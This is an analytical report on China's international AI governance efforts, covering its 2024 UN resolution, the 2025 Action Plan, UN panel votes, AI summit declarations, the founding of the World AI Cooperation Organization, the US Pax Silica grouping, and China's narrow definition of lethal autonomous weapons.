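In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, a resolution that China had drafted. It covers only civilian AI. It encouraged richer countries to share knowledge, run courses, help build research laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so no company has to hand over its technology. It also encouraged member states to protect linguistic diversity, partly by taking account of many languages in the training data for large language models. The only task with a deadline was for the Secretary-General to report on developing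 countries' difficulties "within existing resources", so the resolution brought no new money.

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan. Its thirteen points, as translated in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), are more practical than the 2023 text and include standards for AI's energy and water use, shared datasets, and a system for exchanging information about threats. China asks governments to use AI in hospitals, schools and transport before other sectors do, and to evaluate its security regularly. But the plan has no deadlines or budget and does not make anyone responsible for carrying it out.

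| Subject | Initiative (October 2023) | Assembly resolution (July 2024) | Action Plan (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Chinese proposal | Agreed by all UN members, not binding | Chinese proposal |
| Role of the UN | Talks on an international institution to govern AI | Central role in development cooperation | "Main channel"; support for a scientific panel and a dialogue |
| Open source | Release AI to the public on open-source terms | Consider both benefits and risks | Open flow of "non-sensitive" technical resources |
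| Human control | AI must always remain under it | Not mentioned | "Controllability" is a principle |
| Human rights | Not mentioned by that name | Full respect, promotion and protection | Not mentioned by that name |

The word "non-sensitive" introduces an exception that China did not make in 2023. The export controls China drafted in October 2026 would require licences for the most advanced models.

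China also asked less of the UN in its later texts. The 2023 proposal for an institution to govern AI does not appear in the 2025 plan, which backs two UN bodies that can study and discuss AI but cannot make rules. On the day it published the plan, China proposed its own organisation, WAICO, outside the UN system. In July 2026 Xi called the UN's role "important", which China Today's account of the speech changes to "central".

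### How China negotiated the 2024 resolution

The United States moved first, with a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that the General Assembly adopted in March 2024. Axios reports that the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had worked since December to win China's support and her team took comments from 120 countries. Developing countries secured passages on threats to jobs and the need for electricity and broadband. China signed on as a co-sponsor at the last minute, according to Bloomberg (2024).

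By May China was preparing its own resolution, and a spokeswoman for its UN mission said most developing countries had not fully benefited from AI, according to The Business Standard's *China prepares UN resolution to tap AI for good*. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) describes four rounds of talks with member states, as well as bilateral meetings. Little independent information exists about who asked for what. A survey of UN texts, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists consultations on the Chinese resolution as "Unknown", but records extensive open consultations for the Pact for the Future, a broad UN agreement of September 2024.

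The draft that the UN General Assembly circulated on 25 June had 28 sponsors, none of them Western. By 1 July, when Fu presented it, it had more than 140, including the United States. China Daily reported that he spoke for a group that also included Brazil, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Xinhua wrote that over 140 countries had said yes, but the General Assembly's record lists the resolution as adopted without a vote.

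The final wording suggests that China made concessions to get this support. It uses the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and leaves out China's term "controllable". It also recalls the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and mentions respect for intellectual property, an American concern. Nate Evans, a spokesman for the US mission, said the negotiated text furthered the approach Washington had set out in March. In return, China obtained strong language on the gap between rich and poor countries and a mention of capacity-building centres, which it has since promised to develop.

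Fu said that China also wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, but the resolution's wording is weaker. In it, the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation, while calling the UN's role in AI capacity-building only "important".

Bloomberg called the result largely symbolic, but it gave China a platform. China and Zambia lead a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building, and more than 120 representatives attended its meeting at UN headquarters in May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026).

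### What became of "unilateral coercive measures"

One clause of the 2023 Initiative, in which China opposed "disrupting the global AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", shows how much of China's position survived these negotiations. At the UN, unilateral coercive measures are sanctions and similar restrictions that a state imposes without the Security Council's approval. China mainly meant the American export controls on chips, then a year old.

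The 2024 resolution does not use the phrase. Two passages come close:

- In the preamble, the Assembly notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI development and cooperation.
- In paragraph 6, it calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI.

Neither passage mentions sanctions, chips or any country. Judging by its wording, the preamble probably contains what was left of China's clause. The United States could accept that language because it considers its chip controls lawful and therefore not covered by it.

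China interpreted the result differently. On the day the resolution was adopted without a vote, Fu criticised a rule the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips. He said American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment, a reference to paragraph 6.

The resolution also reaffirms the UN's 2030 Agenda, the development goals adopted in 2015. In the Agenda, governments strongly urged one another not to impose economic measures that break international law and hold back development. China can cite this stronger wording, but it too covers only measures that break international law.

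China's 2025 Action Plan also leaves out the phrase and asks only that countries "reduce and eliminate technical barriers". Chinese officials have made the sharper complaint only in speeches. The 2024 wording has not restrained Washington, which tightened its chip rules again in November 2026. The clause failed as a legal restriction on the chip controls, but China can still use it as a talking point, in a form that more than 140 countries sponsored.

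### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future, to set up the two bodies that the advisory body had recommended. Neither can make binding rules. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI review existing research and report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, with companies and others taking part.

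Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on how the bodies would work, and the Assembly approved the terms by consensus in August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still expected strong capacity-building. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence.

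The American position hardened within weeks. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States was absent when the UN launched the Dialogue the next day, though Microsoft and Meta took part.

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly considered the Secretary-General's list of members for the AI panel. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

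| Decision | For | Against | Abstained | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | No vote | – | – | Co-sponsor | Author |
| Chinese resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | No vote | – | – | Author | Co-sponsor |
| Terms of the panel and Dialogue, August 2025 | No vote | – | – | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| Members of the panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | For | Against |

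Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian expert's ties to state institutions. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour along with China and Russia, according to Newsday, so the vote did not split between China and the West. Another 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

Two of the 40 experts are American and two are Chinese: Song Haitao and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business. After the vote, China's representative asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the experience of countries at different stages of development. The request is consistent with what China has said since 2023. But the panel's members have limited time, and putting capacity-building first would leave less for questions such as loss of control, which Xi also says he takes seriously.

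The panel's supporters disagree mainly about its independence. CSIS notes that many Western governments want experts to lead it on merit, while many developing countries insist that states should shape it. Britain urged the members to agree on how they will use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. China's principle of equal states fits better with the developing countries' view, which would give a government unhappy with a finding more chance to influence it.

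### Statements in the Security Council

China's statements in the Security Council have combined warnings about AI with criticism of the United States. At the Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that AI must not become a "runaway horse". In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "high fences around a small yard", echoing "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for its narrow but strict technology controls. He also said that AI should not become a game for a club of wealthy nations.

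The debate on 23 September 2026 was unusual because company heads spoke. France, which chaired the meeting, invited the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot were also expected to brief the Council. The article, from the state-run Global Times, calls this the second time AI had been on the Council's agenda, which overlooks the 2025 debate. It also reports that China had released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, with a revised list of risks.

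Fu accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly, and rejected "banding together into a petty us-versus-them clique", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He warned that splitting the world into technological camps would produce incompatible standards and endanger security. The concern is reasonable because separate systems make it harder to share warnings about a dangerous flaw, but China's own campaign for independence from foreign chips and software also contributes to the split.

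Fu also said that technology companies should accept legal regulation and public oversight. He wanted humans to keep the final decision in military uses of AI, according to CCTV. He called for a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible, according to the Russian site CNews, citing Politico. In 2023 the Initiative had recommended a "gradual approach".

Kratsios replied for the United States that fast progress in AI was no reason to pause it or constrain it with "new global governance structures", and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". The US government believes that countries should regulate AI under their own sovereignty, and that UN rules could slow American companies and give China more influence over them. Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to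 EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

China and the United States both appeal to sovereignty, but China says that sovereign states should write common rules together, while the United States says that each should write its own. China's position, like the American one, obliges it to accept little. Under consensus, China could block any rule it disliked. As long as the United States refuses to negotiate, China can also call for a global system without saying which inspections or limits it would accept.

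Five days after the Shenzhen summit, Fu told another Council debate that AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace or escalate conflicts, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He again called on states to cooperate, as China has consistently done in its UN statements on AI.

### What China signed at the AI summits

The AI summits are a good test of China's principle because the host chooses the guests. Each summit produced at least one voluntary text, and the hosts publicly named the governments that supported it.

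| Summit | Text | China's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed, as did the United States | Stated: China was willing to cooperate, and all countries have equal rights to develop AI |
| Bletchley Park, second day | Statement on governments testing models before and after release | Not among the supporters | Inferred: Britain held this session for a smaller group |
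| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration by leaders | Not among the supporters | Inferred: China did not take part in the leaders' session |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement on safety, innovation and inclusion | Did not sign, though it sent a representative | None stated |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed; the United States and Britain did not | Inferred: the text stresses access for developing countries and the UN's work |
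| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed, as did the United States | Inferred: the text is voluntary and stresses wider access to AI |

China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration suggests that it will join bodies in which developing countries do not have a majority. Britain and most other G7 members were among the 28 countries that supported the declaration. The text dealt mainly with severe risks from the most advanced models, which China's diplomats then mentioned less often than development. By signing, China accepted that such models could cause "catastrophic" harm. The declaration contained no specific obligations, and signing it gave China a place in a discussion from which some British politicians had wanted to exclude it.

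China's refusal to sign the ministers' statement in Seoul is harder to explain. The statement warned of models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons or could evade human oversight, but China had accepted similar warnings at Bletchley, so the subject alone is unlikely to have been the obstacle. The signatories also promised to work towards shared thresholds for severe risk, and the summit promoted a network of government safety institutes that China had no part in. Chinese officials may have been unwilling to endorse a process that others had designed. They may also have preferred to put their effort into a text China controlled, the resolution that the General Assembly adopted less than six weeks later.

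China and about 60 others signed the Paris summit's statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice-President JD Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation, and Britain said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little on national security. Britain's criticism is fair. The statement contained much less about dangerous models than the Bletchley declaration did, and the New Delhi summit continued in the same direction. China has supported the summits most consistently since they turned from testing frontier models to spreading the benefits of AI.

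## The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), will host it in Shanghai, and keeps the official records of its founding treaty. By contrast, others had a large part in writing the rules of the UN's AI bodies and the texts of the summits.

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents WAICO as the first body of its kind, which is true in a narrow sense. The Global Partnership on AI has brought governments together since 2020, but it works within the OECD and has no treaty of its own.

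### From proposal to signature

When Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in July 2025, it had no text or members. Representatives of more than 30 countries, including Germany and South Korea, attended a meeting about it in Shanghai that day. Vladimir Putin backed the idea in talks with Xi in February 2026, according to the Russian news agency Interfax. But Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that no government had formally announced it would join before the day of the signing.

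On 17 June 2026, Chinese officials told a press conference that they were speeding up preparations, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's foreign-language channel. The signing followed four weeks later. Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* reports that Kazakhstan put the draft agreement online for public comment until 15 July. Its minister signed the next day, which left little chance that any comment would change the text.

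Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed on 16 July. The conference that opened in Shanghai the next day drew officials from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many governments therefore sent officials but did not sign.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This brought the total to 37, one fewer than the 38 founding members that Chinese officials now count.

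### Whether the agreement is in force

Signing a treaty of this kind shows that a government intends to join. Each government then approves the treaty under its own law and notifies the depositary, the state that keeps the official records (China, for WAICO). The treaty takes effect once enough governments have done this, and it binds only them.

The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to do so and would keep working to get the organisation running, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, then signed a decree accepting the agreement and told his foreign ministry to notify Beijing, the state broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November.

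The Russian accounting site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. The actual date depends on how many approvals the treaty requires. China's International Organization for Mediation, in Hong Kong, needed only three, and its convention took effect in August 2025, three months after the signing. If WAICO's threshold is similar, its agreement will soon be in force if it is not already, but a threshold of ten or more could mean another year's wait.

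The official accounts do not name a head of the organisation or give a budget. As host and sponsor, China will probably pay much of the early cost, since hosts of new organisations often provide the building and some of the staff.

### Purposes, organs and powers

Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It is meant to promote cooperation on AI and its governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The wording is broad enough that almost any government could accept it.

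Other members give more detail about what the organisation will do:

- **Matching supply and demand.** Belarus's Ministry of Communications and Informatization's *The Republic of Belarus became a co-founder* (2026) describes a platform that would connect countries that need AI with those that supply it.
- **Standards.** RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body that links the communications authorities of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards and making systems work together.
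- **Open source and skills.** Both accounts include support for open-source AI, and the Belarusian ministry adds help with training.

The draft that Kazakhstan published limited cooperation to civilian uses, which keeps military AI off the agenda.

WAICO has only two organs. Article 5(1) creates a Council and a Secretariat, and Article 6(1) makes the Council the decision-making body, according to Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions, and the Council can admit observers, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, the European standards bodies' office in China. Observer status could suit a European government that wants to watch WAICO without joining it.

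The official summaries don't explain how the Council votes. If each state has one vote and a majority decides, 37 smaller economies could outvote China. If votes depend on contributions, China could control most decisions. Xi has called for global AI governance by consensus, which would let China block any decision but give smaller members such as Laos the same power.

WAICO's power to set standards is also unclear. Magliveras asks whether it could adopt binding principles or guidelines for AI without a further treaty. It could do so only if the agreement lets the Council bind members, and the published functions suggest weaker powers. The Russian government's version refers to making technical standards more consistent, and Kazakhstan's AI ministry expected no negative legal consequences from joining.

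Standards can influence what governments buy even when they aren't binding. For example, a health ministry in Central Asia that wants software to read X-rays might have no test of its own and copy a WAICO standard into its tender. If that standard follows a Chinese one, Chinese suppliers will already have passed the test, while a Korean or German supplier must pay to be tested again. The next ministry to buy such software is likely to copy the tender.

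Trade law could strengthen the effect. Under World Trade Organization rules, members are supposed to base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards, and a standards body counts as international if it is open to all members. WAICO says it welcomes every country. It would still have to compete with the older ISO, IEC and ITU, to which most countries belong and where Chinese experts already hold many posts.

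China published two further documents around the July conference: the planning commission's action plan on computing power and data, and an initiative on governing AI agents. The action plan is meant for Chinese agencies and does not bind WAICO's members. In Chinese diplomacy, an initiative is a proposal for others to endorse, like Xi's 2023 initiative. Agents would be a natural early subject for WAICO because few countries have rules for them yet, and China's own standards committee made them a priority for 2026.

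### The members

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Middle East | 13, including China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Qatar | Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | 10, including Algeria, Egypt and South Africa | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | None |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

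The regional totals come from Reuters, which counted 12 Asian countries. Reuters seems to have left China out, because the total would otherwise be 28. News.ru's *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ* (2026) names Algeria and South Africa among the founders, and Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Qatar and Egypt.

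Governments and news agencies have named 26 of the 38 members. By the World Bank's income groups of July 2025, 20 are middle-income countries, three are high-income (Russia, Qatar and Brunei) and two are low-income (Sudan and Togo). The Bank does not classify Venezuela. The share of poor countries among all 38 is probably higher, since seven of the 12 members not yet named are African.

The best-known members have different reasons to join. Russia is under Western sanctions and has its own AI developers. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said membership would help sell Russian AI abroad, according to Interfax. Kazakhstan's AI ministry wants to exchange expertise and close a technological gap. Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies that trade heavily with both China and the West, and their signatures make it harder to describe WAICO as a club of Beijing's political allies. Pakistan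 has long been one of China's closest partners and already uses China's weather-warning system.

No G7 country or European Union member signed, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. Further signatures at the end of July did not change that, though Serbia and Georgia are candidates to join the EU. The countries that develop most of the world's leading AI outside China are therefore absent. Guo's invitation to more countries is general, so on its face it includes the United States. But American officials have rejected global governance of AI even at the UN, so they are unlikely to accept it from an organisation in Shanghai.

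WAICO also overlaps heavily with groups that China already belongs to. At least nine of the ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization have signed. India, the tenth, is not among the named signatories.

### The United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he described WAICO as a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, Xinhua reported. His attendance was good publicity for China, but WAICO is not part of the UN. The General Assembly does not approve its budget, appoint its staff or review its decisions.

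Belarus's ministry lists support for the UN's work on AI governance among WAICO's tasks. That support could mean helping poor countries prepare for the UN's yearly dialogue, which many of them cannot staff properly. It could also mean agreeing on positions in Shanghai and then presenting them in Geneva as the view of 38 states.

Magliveras argues that if WAICO produced rules on AI, the UN would find it hard to leave the organisation out of its dialogue. This is realistic, because the UN already gives many outside organisations a place in its meetings. In 2018, for example, the General Assembly made the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), another body that China founded, a permanent observer. Magliveras also asks how the UN's scientific panel could ignore WAICO's work if the panel had to draft a legal instrument, but this is a remote possibility because the panel has no mandate to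 write law.

### The precedent of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

Xi proposed the AIIB in 2013 to pay for roads, power stations and other infrastructure. When 21 Asian governments signed a first agreement in October 2014, the bank was in much the same position as WAICO is now. It had no G7 members, and the United States openly doubted its purpose. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, but the United States and Japan did not join.

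WAICO could also attract Western members later, but the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank offered them more. Its members bought shares in an institution with $100 billion in capital, and their companies could bid for its contracts. London also hoped to win Chinese financial business. WAICO has announced no comparable benefits.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's record on independence is mixed. China can block major decisions, such as the choice of president, because they need 75% of the votes and it holds about 26%. Both presidents so far have been former Chinese vice-ministers of finance. In 2023 the bank's Canadian communications chief, Bob Pickard, resigned and said that Communist Party members dominated it. The bank denied this, and Canada suspended its dealings with the bank.

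On the other hand, India has been the bank's largest borrower, despite deadly clashes on its border with China. The bank also put its projects in Russia and Belarus on hold in March 2022, while Beijing was refusing to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Because the bank borrows from international investors, it had strong reasons to avoid a sanctioned economy, and its European shareholders would probably have objected if it hadn't.

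WAICO has no European shareholders and needs no investors, so any pressure for it to be independent will have to come from its own members, several of which owe China a lot of money. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are best placed to apply that pressure.

### Three readings of the organisation

Supporters see WAICO as a voice for states that have none elsewhere. Their best evidence is the 118 countries that belong to none of the leading AI initiatives outside the UN. Laos, Tajikistan and Togo are not members of the G7, the G20 or the OECD, but they are founding members of WAICO with the same formal status as China. However, 80 of the 118 countries would be left out even if every WAICO member came from that group, and several members, including Brazil, Indonesia and Russia, already belong to the G20.

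WAICO also gives its members limited influence, because they can talk to China about Chinese models but have no more influence than before over OpenAI or Google. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) quotes an Asian diplomat who was careful to say that China "portrays itself" as speaking for developing countries.

Sceptics think WAICO will mainly spread Chinese technology and standards. Its functions fit this reading best. A platform that matches supply with demand will mostly bring buyers to Chinese companies, because China is by far the largest AI supplier among the members. The Commerce Ministry has already promised, in its draft export controls, to help exports that support technology-sharing among WAICO members. The Business Times argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without having authority over it, and the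 X-ray tender shows how that could happen.

WAICO could benefit its members even as a channel for Chinese technology, since a country may want cheap Chinese software and good advice on using it. The risk is that the advice would come from the seller. A secretariat that honestly compared Chinese, American and local systems would give members a comparison that many of them lack, but it would sometimes have to advise them against buying Chinese systems.

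WAICO may also end up doing very little. Its purposes are vague, its known obligations are few, and more than a year after Li's speech it had no publicly known head, budget or work programme. China has an incentive to celebrate the signing whatever comes next, because it lets Beijing present itself as a builder of institutions while Washington refuses to take part. But China has put political effort into WAICO, and its legislature approved the treaty within four months. The AIIB opened more than two years after Xi proposed it, so a slow first year is weak evidence that WAICO will do little.

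The three readings are compatible to some extent, since a body can give Togo a hearing and sell Chinese software on the same day. Some facts would show which of them is closest:

| What to watch | A voice for excluded states | A channel for Chinese technology | A gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council decisions | Members sometimes amend or reject Chinese proposals | Chinese proposals pass largely unchanged | The Council seldom meets |
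| Secretariat | Staff from many countries, including in senior posts | Mostly Chinese officials and company experts | Few permanent staff |
| Money | Several governments contribute, and the accounts are public | China pays, and the money goes to Chinese suppliers | No budget of any size |
| Standards | Members help write them | They follow Chinese national standards | None appear |
| Projects | Suppliers from several countries win them | Chinese companies win nearly all of them | Conferences and short visits |

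The first head's nationality will be weaker evidence of Beijing's influence over WAICO than the other items in the table, since the AIIB has had Chinese presidents and still acted at times against what Beijing might have preferred. WAICO's accounts and the names of its suppliers would be the best evidence, if it publishes them.

### Pax Silica

The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to build supply chains for minerals, chips, data centres and energy among countries it trusts. In practice this means relying less on China. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the mineral used to make silicon for chips.

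Pax Silica had 15 member countries by June 2026, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), which names 14 of them, presumably leaving out the United States. Twelve of the 14 are high-income countries, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, and the other two are India and the Philippines. Only three of WAICO's 26 known members are high-income countries.

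| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state | United States | China |
| Form | Countries sign a declaration | Countries ratify a treaty that creates an organisation |
| Subject | Minerals, chips, energy, data centres | Use of AI, skills, standards, governance |
| What a member hopes to gain | Investment and secure supplies | Technology, training and a seat |

Pax Silica is legally weaker than WAICO, but its members control more of what AI development needs. Japanese companies make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, and South Korean companies make most of the advanced memory that AI chips use. China controls most rare-earth refining and could use that power without a WAICO decision.

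Kazakhstan has joined both. Zhaslan Madiyev, its deputy prime minister and AI minister, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. Joining both makes sense for Kazakhstan because it has minerals that the American side wants, which it hopes to process at home, and it also wants to build data centres. It also borders China and trades heavily with it. Qatar appears on both lists too.

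So far neither group makes its members choose, perhaps because neither requires much of them. Conflicts would arise over specific projects. If Kazakhstan fills a large data centre with American chips, the US rule of November 2026 would require a licence before Chinese companies could use more than a limited part of it. A WAICO plan to share computing power among members could then conflict with American law, and Kazakhstan would have to decide which partner's equipment to buy.

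## China's position on autonomous weapons and military AI

The UN resolution that China drafted in 2024 covers only civilian AI, as did the draft WAICO agreement that Kazakhstan published. China prefers to discuss weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has 128 parties and restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus and have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

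China defines autonomous weapons much more narrowly than most governments and campaigners do. The broader definition covers any weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The person who launched it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Under this definition, a remotely piloted drone does not count if a person decides on every strike, and a weapon can count without using AI.

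### The five features

China set out its definition in a paper for the Geneva talks in April 2018. A lethal autonomous weapon has five features, as quoted in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law:

1. **Lethality.** It carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. **No way to stop it.** Once it has started, nobody can end the operation.
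4. **Indiscriminate effect.** It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
5. **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

The first two are close to the usual definition, though the second is stricter because it requires that humans have no control at any point in the task, not only when the weapon selects and attacks a target. The usual definition does not include the other three.

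On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation said it wanted a new CCW protocol to ban fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban would cover only their use, according to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). Countries could therefore still develop and stockpile them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 similarly banned the use of poison gas but not its possession, and several parties kept large stocks for decades. Stocks of autonomous weapons would be even harder to detect than gas stocks, because a software update could turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one.

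### The 2022 paper

In its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), China instead used the same five features to describe "unacceptable" weapons, which it would prohibit. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous but always stay under human control. People can suspend them at any time and use them in compliance with the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions.

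China proposed to prohibit only weapons with "all of the five characteristics". It also wrote that the list was not exhaustive, which could make the ban narrower if a prohibited weapon must also have any further characteristics, or broader if a further characteristic could be enough by itself.

China wanted acceptable weapons to be regulated, but with each government choosing its own measures. It suggested training the people who build and operate the weapons, sharing experience, and writing ethical norms.

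China defends this approach by arguing that autonomy does not always cause harm. An attack has several stages, from observing to acting, and a weapon that is autonomous at one stage will not necessarily kill indiscriminately. China says a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences and restrict peaceful uses of the technology. It also wants the talks to set aside systems that do not use autonomy to kill, such as reconnaissance drones.

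### Three weapons under China's definition

The first case is a loitering munition that an operator can recall. It is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The second is a swarm of armed drones that chooses its own targets among enemy vehicles and cannot be recalled after launch. The third is a gun that defends a ship against missiles. It fires automatically when its radar detects a fast incoming object, because a sailor would be too slow.

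| Feature | Loitering munition with recall | Drone swarm without recall | Automatic ship defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control throughout | No | Yes | No |
| No way to stop it | No | Yes | No |
| Indiscriminate effect | No | No | No |
| Evolution | No | No | No |
| Banned under China's 2022 proposal | No | No | No |

The loitering munition has only one of the five features in China's definition, lethality. A working recall command is enough to rule out the second and third features, the absence of human control throughout the mission and the impossibility of termination, even if the operator has no time to use it. One person watching fifty munitions that each dive within seconds of finding a target could stop very few of them.

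The swarm comes closest to falling under the ban but still lacks two features. It does not attack regardless of target, because its software looks for enemy vehicles. On a plain reading, this would hold even if it often mistook school buses for troop carriers, because China's test describes a weapon that does not distinguish between targets, rather than one that misidentifies them. The swarm also does not evolve if its developers finish training its software before launch, which most armed forces would want for predictability. If the swarm had a recall command, it would have only the first feature, like the loitering munition.

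The swarm also falls into a gap between China's two categories. It lacks two of the five features an unacceptable weapon must have, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. The 2022 paper has no third category. A recallable munition could fall into the same gap if an enemy jammed its radio link.

The ship's gun is the easiest case. The crew can switch it off, it fires at missiles, not people, and many navies, including China's, have used such guns for decades. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers it, but most supporters of a treaty would restrict where and how it operates rather than ban it. Some restriction makes sense, since even these guns can hit the wrong target. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's automatic gun shot down an American aircraft during an exercise, though both crew members survived.

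China's proposed ban would also allow a weapon that finds and attacks people without anyone approving the strike, as long as a commander could stop it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends prohibiting all autonomous weapons that directly target people, as well as unpredictable ones, and restricting the rest.

### Arguments over the narrow ban

Critics say that a ban covering only weapons with all five of China's features would bind nobody. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, so any weapon with the fourth feature, indiscriminate effects, would be unlawful without a new treaty. Commanders would also have little use for a weapon with all five, because it could attack their own troops and they could not call it back.

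In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum argues that this position requires Beijing to give up very little. The ban covers only weapons with all five features, so it leaves out many of the autonomous systems that China is developing. Some of these could fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers in a crowded area. Mako thinks China's approach is closer to having a person supervise a weapon, with the ability to stop it, than to requiring a person to approve every strike. He also warns that commanders become harder to hold responsible when a machine makes most of the decisions and the human role is only "appropriate".

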